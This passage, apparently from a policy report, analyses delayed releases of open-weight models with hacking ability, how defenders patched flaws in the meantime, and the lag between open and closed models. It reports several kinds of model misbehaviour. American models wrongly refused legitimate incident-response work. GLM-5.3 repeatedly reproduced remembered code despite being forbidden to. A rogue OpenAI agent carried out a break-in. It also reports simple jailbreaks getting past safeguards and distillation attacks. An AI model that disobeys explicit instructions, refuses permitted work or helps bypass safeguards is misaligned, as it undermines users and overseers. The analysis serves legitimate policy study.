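A developer that hosts a model can read users' requests, subject to its privacy terms, and see what people try to do, which harmful requests get past the refusals, and which legitimate ones the model wrongly refuses. Wrong refusals matter a good deal in security work, because attackers and defenders use the same skills. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by a rogue OpenAI agent, and American models declined to help because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A developer that finds mistakes like this in its logs can retrain the model before releasing the weights, and people who use the weights unmodified will get the improvement.

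None of the three waits was well suited to learning about misuse. gpt-oss had no users during its wait. K3 had many, but only for eleven days, and Moonshot turned many more away. GLM-5.3's users were vetted partners, who may be very good at finding weaknesses but are a poor sample of the people who will later misuse the model. There is no public record of which misuse attempts, if any, Moonshot or Z.ai saw before publishing the weights.

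Even a long public trial would understate what altered weights can do. A capable attacker who knows the weights will be released on July 27 has little reason to reveal a plan on a monitored server on July 20. The attackers a developer does see face the whole system, including filters and account bans that don't apply to a private copy.

Someone with a private copy can also change the software around the model, which can make a large difference. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the autumn, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 scored 4% in the first run, compared with 17.5% for its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed how their software handled the model's reasoning between steps and ran the test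 again, and GLM-5.3 scored 52%.

The weights were the same in both runs. A developer or government that had stopped after the first run would have judged the new model harmless compared with the old one. The institute rightly concluded that failing to see an ability under one set of conditions doesn't show that an open model lacks it, because users can change the conditions freely.

OpenAI's worst-case test addresses much of this problem, and Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 reports nothing comparable. Fine-tuning a model for harm gives some idea of how bad deliberate misuse could get. Watching real users complements this by showing what people try and how often. OpenAI had only the fine-tuning evidence for gpt-oss, and Moonshot was in a position to gather only the evidence from real users for K3.

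### Which repairs survive

Once the weights are public, the first repair a developer loses is filtering on its own servers, because others can run the model without those filters. K3 had seven hosts on OpenRouter on the day of publication. Each host can add its own filters, but Moonshot can't see whether they work.

Trained refusals carry over to the released weights. Attackers can remove them, but Commey argues that they are still useful to the extent that they deter casual misuse. They can also get in the way of legitimate work, so he recommends measuring the two effects separately. Z.ai could reasonably have spent its two weeks on this kind of repair.

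Z.ai could also have considered publishing a less capable version of GLM-5.3. The model's gains in hacking came from later training on a base model it shared with GLM-5.2, so Z.ai could in principle have left some of that training out. This would be a more durable protection than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to train the skill back in rather than just remove the refusals. It would probably also have made the model worse at finding bugs and at programming in general, which is what most customers want it for. There is no indication that Z.ai tried this.

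### What testers found after publication

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In that assessment, GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench, according to 日本時事新聞. This was somewhat higher than the score Z.ai had published, so Z.ai had not exaggerated the danger to attract attention.

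Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too.

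Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if people see open models as reckless. The comparison with Claude also favours Anthropic, because it hosts Claude and can add protections that a downloaded model lacks. Still, the finding about GLM-5.3 fits with what others saw. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the published weights on 13 simulated attacks and that the model refused none. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model.

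The 64–100% figure matters more for casual misuse, the one thing that refusals in an open model might reduce, than for serious attacks. If simple techniques work most of the time, somebody with no skill in fine-tuning can get past the refusals too. Serious attackers would have got past better safeguards as well, a limit that CAISI had noted in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, published by its parent agency, NIST (2026).

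That is a poor result for two weeks of strengthening safeguards, because refusals were what was most likely to improve in that time. But without a matching test from August 14, nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the safeguards were even weaker at the start.

Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer, which suggests that tests based on existing software partly measure memory. Even when Irregular explicitly forbade it to reproduce remembered code, the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answer that way. A company that gives a model like this access to its systems can't assume the model will follow instructions.

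Z.ai can correct this fault only in later releases. The Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, and other people have posted 37 compressed versions.

The Japanese institute's corrected test, published on October 30, is the clearest evidence of how much GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level of attack on 8 of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none. The institute tested Chrome's JavaScript engine without the browser's other protections, and all the flaws were already known, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser. The model has 753 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, but attackers who can't afford that hardware could still use it. The institute mentioned reports of attackers running open models on hijacked cloud accounts.

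### What fits into two weeks

Two weeks is enough for a first round of outside testing. The British and American testers produced their preliminary results on K3 in seven days. The Japanese institute's successful run through ExploitBench took about 74 hours of computing and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. But two weeks leaves little time to correct mistakes like the one in the institute's first run. The institute had reported on October 2, based on its tests of GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3's weights had been due out five weeks before that report.

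Testing during the wait protects people only if a bad result can delay the release. Altman gave no new date when he postponed gpt-oss, which left OpenAI free to take as long as the tests needed. Moonshot announced its release date before the government testers had finished. Z.ai said it would publish the weights after completing its assessments, but it also said how long they would take and set no public standard for the model to meet.

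Two weeks is also enough time for a developer to retrain refusals, or to fine-tune a model for harm if the team and computers are ready. It is too short to train a new base model on data without dangerous material, and far too short to repair much of the world's software. On August 14, Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Landolt and colleagues use an average of about 63 days for fixing a flaw. At that rate, a software maker that learned of a flaw on August 14 would have fixed it in mid-October, seven weeks after the weights were due.

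For those two weeks, the wait did keep attackers from getting an open model that was better at hacking than any other. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best earlier open models, including GLM-5.2, were still months behind closed models. Z.ai could therefore probably have held GLM-5.3 for longer before a rival's release made the delay pointless, which would have given defenders more time to install their patches.

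## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: what defenders repaired

Software makers had only two weeks to prepare for GLM-5.3, but some had already spent months working with a model of similar hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, through Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3's weights were due on August 28, 143 days later. The repairs defenders made in between are the best available evidence of how much hardening a head start of that length produces.

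Nobody planned the interval, because the two models come from different developers and Anthropic had no say in when Z.ai would publish. Defenders therefore worked without knowing their deadline, which they would know if a developer announced a release date for its own weights. They also had 25 fewer days than the 168 that Landolt and colleagues calculate as ideal. But some of the work began before April 7. Mozilla had been using AI models since February to search for flaws in its Firefox browser.

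### How similar the two models are

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, according to the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*. The difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues wrote that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers with similarly capable models, and that such models "have now arrived".

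GLM-5.3 looks weaker at carrying out a whole attack. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, though these were different tests. GLM-5.3 also did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). So August 28 is a reasonable end date for the head start in writing exploits, but defenders may still have had some advantage in other respects.

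### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In Glasswing, partner organisations search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source programs and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

The partners have found more flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. In October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 33,000 high or critical flaws in the partners' software and open-source programs combined. It thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

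Neither announcement gives the number of flaws the partners fixed, though there are signs that it was large. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But readers can't work out what share of the 129,000 the partners had repaired by August 28. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained of this kind of secrecy after the May update, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objecting to having to take Anthropic's word for it.

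The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a count for most stages:

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | At least 1,587 | No count | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
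| Patch installed by users | No count | No count | No count |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which includes flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

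A *candidate* is anything Claude flags as a possible flaw. Outside security firms try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without this check, so some of those may be false alarms.

The September column is closest to the day GLM-5.3's weights were due. By then, maintainers had patched 421 flaws, while at least 23,000 candidates had never reached a maintainer. Many of those candidates may be duplicates or mistakes, but the code is public, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 can search it too. Z.ai said its own search had found flaws in 269 projects. Other people were also finding the same flaws as Anthropic. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

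Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even Anthropic's patch count is too high. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. He called this "a staggering failure". But the ledger probably undercounts fixes, because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches and keeps most details secret until a flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity himself has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

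His doubts about the quality of the findings are harder to dismiss. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a 94% confirmation rate doesn't mean that 94% of the findings needed repair.

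### Why repairs were slow

Anthropic acknowledged in May that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and patch them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

Anthropic said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. An average taken six weeks into the project can include only repairs finished within those six weeks, so the true average is probably much longer.

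Patching went much faster where companies were fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool called Claude Security, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. The flaws may not have been equally difficult, but who had to do the repairs seems to have mattered more than which model found the flaws. Extending a head start without helping maintainers might mostly add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

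In October, Anthropic tried to work around its shortage of reviewers with a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from the service and had examined 34 by November 6. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were real flaws of low severity. Checking such reports takes time that a maintainer could spend on patches.

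### The Firefox repairs

Firefox is the best-documented success. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers and Mozilla searched the browser for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, the public model of the time. They found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Mozilla shipped the repairs in Firefox 148.

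Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws. Firefox 150 fixed all of them, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Firefox 150 came out in the week of April 21, two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing and about four months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

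Mozilla could move this fast because its own staff can confirm a flaw, repair it and ship the new version to users without waiting for a volunteer to respond.

An attacker would have to combine some of the 271 flaws with other flaws to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a *sandbox*, a restricted process that limits what a malicious page can reach. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that a number of the flaws allowed an escape from the sandbox, which is useful only to an attacker who has already used another flaw to break into the restricted process. Fixing them is still worthwhile because a complete attack needs a way out of the sandbox. Automated testing had for years missed one of the bugs, which was in the way Firefox laid out very long tables.

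### From patched to installed

The public figures for Glasswing go no further than the release of patches, but hardening begins only when users install them. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed. Mozilla counted the fixes it shipped but not the computers that received them. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users probably had version 150 long before August. Quick updating is much less likely for a code library built into routers or industrial equipment, whose owners may not know the library is there.

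Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the ratings company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If most of that time passes between a fix's release and its installation, a fix had to be out by about May 28 to be in place by August 28. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By this rough estimate, most of the open-source patches from the 143 days reached a typical user too late.

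Partners that joined later also had a shorter head start. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes how Anthropic began with about 50 partners and was adding more by early June. An organisation that joined then had about twelve weeks instead of twenty to find its flaws, write the patches and get them installed.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The danger lasts through the *patch gap*, the time between a security fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Fixes to open-source software like Firefox often appear in the public code before the developer ships them.

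Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* had tested how well the company's own models could exploit this. (An *N-day* is a flaw that already has a public fix.) Mythos Preview produced working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. At that point, most of the people who could use Mythos Preview were defenders.

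Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, then tested whether an open model could do the same (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave GLM-5.3 the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model could use only information available on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

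GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had told the model this was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The researchers also tried to attack Chrome and failed after spending about $100,000. They spent over $100,000 on Firefox as well, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials, so the Chrome figure shouldn't be compared directly with the $1,000 for Firefox. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed against Chrome. A criminal attacking Firefox would have to pay some of the same preparation costs, but could then repeat the attack on each new version fairly cheaply.

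The attacks in the experiment worked on the current version of Firefox, so even users who installed every update on the day it came out would have been vulnerable. Only Mozilla could close that part of the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the public release faster.

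It also complicates the case for a head start. A project like Glasswing leads to more fixes, and each published fix gives attackers another clue. Defenders gain if users install the fix before attackers can use the clue, so a wave of patches just before an open model arrives could leave people exposed for a while. The 271 repairs in April also had not made Firefox safe. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

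### The surge of disclosures in October

In October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Late in the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a major security incident, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

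On October 6, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, wrote that if Mythos had been accidentally released with open weights in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought the release would have led to more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

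Lambert (2026) returned to the question on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He still largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to AI safety writers who had predicted a period of instability.

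Others had expected much worse. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have previously unknown flaws in nearly all software. Saxe objected on different grounds in July, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models matter more than restricted ones because criminals can run them privately and use them to help with every stage of an attack. If he is right, the defenders' head start had partly ended before GLM-5.3 appeared.

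The surge doesn't settle the argument, because a month with many disclosures may be one in which defenders found many flaws. Lambert saw the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working, and his account doesn't trace any of the October incidents to GLM-5.3. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The head start may have given people time to fix the others, or the others may never have been much use to attackers.

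The absence of a disaster with GLM-5.3 in September is weaker evidence about April than Lambert suggests, because defenders had had 143 days to prepare. Anyone attacking Firefox with an open-weight Mythos in April could have looked for 271 flaws that were gone by September. But the rest of the repair record supports Lambert's argument. If maintainers had patched only 421 of the open-source flaws and much of the world still saw no disaster, those repairs can't be the main reason. The partners' unpublished patch counts would help to show how much repairs mattered.

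It is also early to judge. In June, Anthropic's deputy security chief estimated that open models would catch up in seven to ten months and that about 18 hard months would follow. The first estimate already looks too long, at least for writing exploits. Even counted from April, seven months would have lasted until November, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than five months. If the second estimate is right and the hard period began on August 28, it will last until the end of February 2028. Lambert's first post came less than six weeks into that period.

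## How quickly competitors publish an equivalent model

GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits in less than five months, and Anthropic could not postpone it. Any developer that withholds weights faces the same limit, because the delay stops protecting anyone once somebody else publishes an equivalent model. In 2019, the Brown students' copy of GPT-2 ended the protection from its delay after 189 days. How long a developer can expect that protection to last today depends on the open-closed lag.

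### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag on a given day, its researchers take the highest-scoring open-weight model available and find the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. They then average the lag over every day in a period.

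For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 18, 2025). Judged by scores alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out. The gap would keep growing until someone published a better open model.

Epoch AI's headline figure for January to May 2026 is an average lag of four months. This is lower than the example suggests because the test resolves uncertainty in the scores in favor of open models. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the test required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months.

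The gap in points also supports the longer estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 8 points in about seven months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and 7 points, but that average covered nearly three years, so the change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind.

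The measured lags are somewhat longer for hacking ability, which matters more for most decisions about delay. In July 2026, UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

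| Measure | Open models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6–7 months |

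Another estimate, by Lyptus Research, is about 5.7 months. The Decoder reported that Lyptus measured models by how long a person would need to do the hacking tasks they can complete.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so its score matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Yet GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were almost level in Anthropic's exploit tests, which implies a lag of under five months. Defenders who want to know when attackers will have a particular skill are better served by tests of that skill, because an average can hide a strength.

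Published estimates understate the lag for two reasons. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so the real frontier may be further ahead. However, UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do because it made no special effort to improve their performance, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

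All of these figures show how old frontier models were when open models matched them, but a developer deciding how long to wait needs to know how soon somebody will match a model that is new today. UK AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Results from GLM-5.3 partly answered that question within weeks, at least for exploits.

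### Equal scores, unequal models

A substitute has to be good enough for an attacker's purpose, and a benchmark score is only a rough guide to that. Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones at some kinds of programming but were well behind at professional office work. On a test that requires finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That difference may matter to an attacker who needs to search a huge codebase, but it won't matter to one who is writing phishing emails.

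A low price can make an open model more useful than you would expect from its score. UK AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker using GLM-5.2 could therefore make almost twice as many attempts for the same money.

An open model that scores a little lower than a hosted one may still be the better tool for an attacker if it refuses less. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the non-profit SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. An open model can therefore become an adequate substitute for a hosted model before its scores catch up. It isn't an equally good substitute for the withheld weights, since an attacker could strip the refusals from those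 as well.

Models with equal scores can also need very different hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 tied Kimi K3 on one general index. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Some organisations could run GLM-5.3 on their own machines but not K3, so K3 was no substitute for them.

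People with a single consumer graphics card wait longest for an equivalent model they can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A developer withholding a small model may therefore have more time than the usual lag between competitors suggests, because people with one card can't run a rival's much larger model.

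### The most a delay can achieve

Suppose that a developer could publish a model now but waits *m* months, and that the first adequate substitute appears after *s* months. The delay withholds the capability for

min(*m*, *s*)

months, meaning whichever number is smaller. Waiting beyond *s* still keeps the developer's own weights private, but attackers no longer need them.

| Situation | Planned wait (*m*) | First substitute (*s*) | Capability withheld | Remaining wait |
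|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer waits briefly | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| The same developer waits a year | 12 months | 5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Equal models are already public | 3 months | 0 months | 0 months | 3 months |

Throughout a three-month delay, the capability is kept from people who need the weights. The developer is then the first to publish it, two months before a rival would have. If defenders are still installing patches then, the developer has ended the delay too early.

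If a rival publishes a model with the same capability five months into a twelve-month wait, the remaining seven months protect almost nobody from that capability. Meanwhile, hospitals, researchers and small companies go without the weights, unless the rival's model suits them equally well. The developer may have commercial reasons for the extra months, as xAI probably does, but it can't justify them as protection against attackers who already have a substitute.

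If a competitor has already published the weights of an equivalent model, a delay doesn't keep any capability from attackers, though the developer may still want a week or two to fix faults in its own model. The models must be equivalent in the dangerous skill, not just in general ability. Kimi K3's weights were already public while Z.ai was withholding GLM-5.3, and the two models were equal in general ability. But GLM-5.3 was much better at building exploits, so Z.ai was withholding a capability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

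Z.ai's position also shows why published lags can't always be used for *s*. They measure how far the best open model is behind the best closed one, which is the right comparison for a company like Anthropic. But a developer that already leads the open models needs to know how far ahead it is of the *next* open developer, and that lead may be much shorter.

No developer knows *s* when it starts to wait. If the lag is between four and seven months, a six-month delay might withhold the capability for anywhere from four to six months. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because leaks can end a delay sooner and attackers who get past the safeguards on a hosted model already have some of the benefit.

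### Copying from a hosted model

A developer may shorten its own lead by hosting the model, because a competitor can send it huge numbers of questions and train a weaker model on the answers. This is called *distillation*, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying can therefore start within about a day of a closed release.

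By September the campaigns had apparently grown. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

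These figures show that companies tried to copy Claude, but they don't measure how much the companies gained. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips. According to Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3, and the credit belongs to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training.

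The most careful estimate comes from Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho thinks distillation can let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy. That would narrow but not close the gap between Anthropic and a rival with a tenth of its computing power. The amount of data isn't the obstacle, since researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

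However, distilled models lose quality as they get smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Models generally learn to reason by a lot of trial and error of their own, which a competitor still has to pay for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws this way, though it may also have copied from other models.

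Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of a public API, a practice known as distillation. Limiting access to vetted defenders gives competitors far less to train on, but it also excludes most other defenders. Distillation is a better argument for restricting access during the closed period than for publishing the weights immediately, since a competitor with the weights could copy the model even more easily.

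Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by roughly 90 to 99%. One of them stops users from extracting the model's reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). If copying has been important in keeping the open-closed lag short, the lag should widen in 2027, provided these defences last and other companies adopt them. It might also widen for other reasons, such as a growing difference in computing power.

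### Is it pointless to wait alone?

The argument against waiting alone is that if a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway, the developer that waits loses users and influence while attackers simply use the rival's model. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He had some official support, since the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

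His timing was premature. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 came much closer two months later, and those two months are part of the time a delay is meant to provide. The shortest lag in the British tests was four months, which is nearly twice the average time that Landolt and colleagues use for fixing a flaw. Mozilla's big round of Firefox repairs took far less time. A short delay can therefore still be useful when the lag is short, though a long one would be wasteful.

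The argument also depends on rivals' releases being certain, but only a few developers publish models near the frontier. In UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, the only open models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September 2025. Without GLM-5.2, the best open model tested would have been at least eight months behind in June instead of seven, and probably more, because Sonnet 4.5 was not itself a leading model at hacking. If Z.ai had waited, an open substitute for other developers' withheld weights would have arrived later. Ho points out that the gap depends heavily on which companies choose to publish.

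Competing developers can each use the others' releases as a reason not to wait. Suppose two developers finish equally dangerous models on the same day, and everyone else is five months behind. If one waits five months and the other publishes immediately, the delay withholds nothing. If both wait, they withhold the capability for five months. Each can truthfully say that waiting alone would achieve nothing, but if both act on that reasoning, neither will ever wait.

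If two developers each prefer to delay publishing as long as the other does, they mainly need to trust each other. In 2019, Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's release schedule without a contract. But if each would make a lot of money by publishing first, a promise probably won't be enough, and someone would have to enforce the delay.

### Could governments bind rivals together?

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 American officials were considering procurement restrictions and security warnings to limit Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would in effect require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. On July 24, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would stifle competition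 or drive innovation overseas (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

By September, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation. A ban would have done little to enforce a delay. It could have stopped law-abiding American companies from using Kimi K3, but it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the model or criminals from downloading it.

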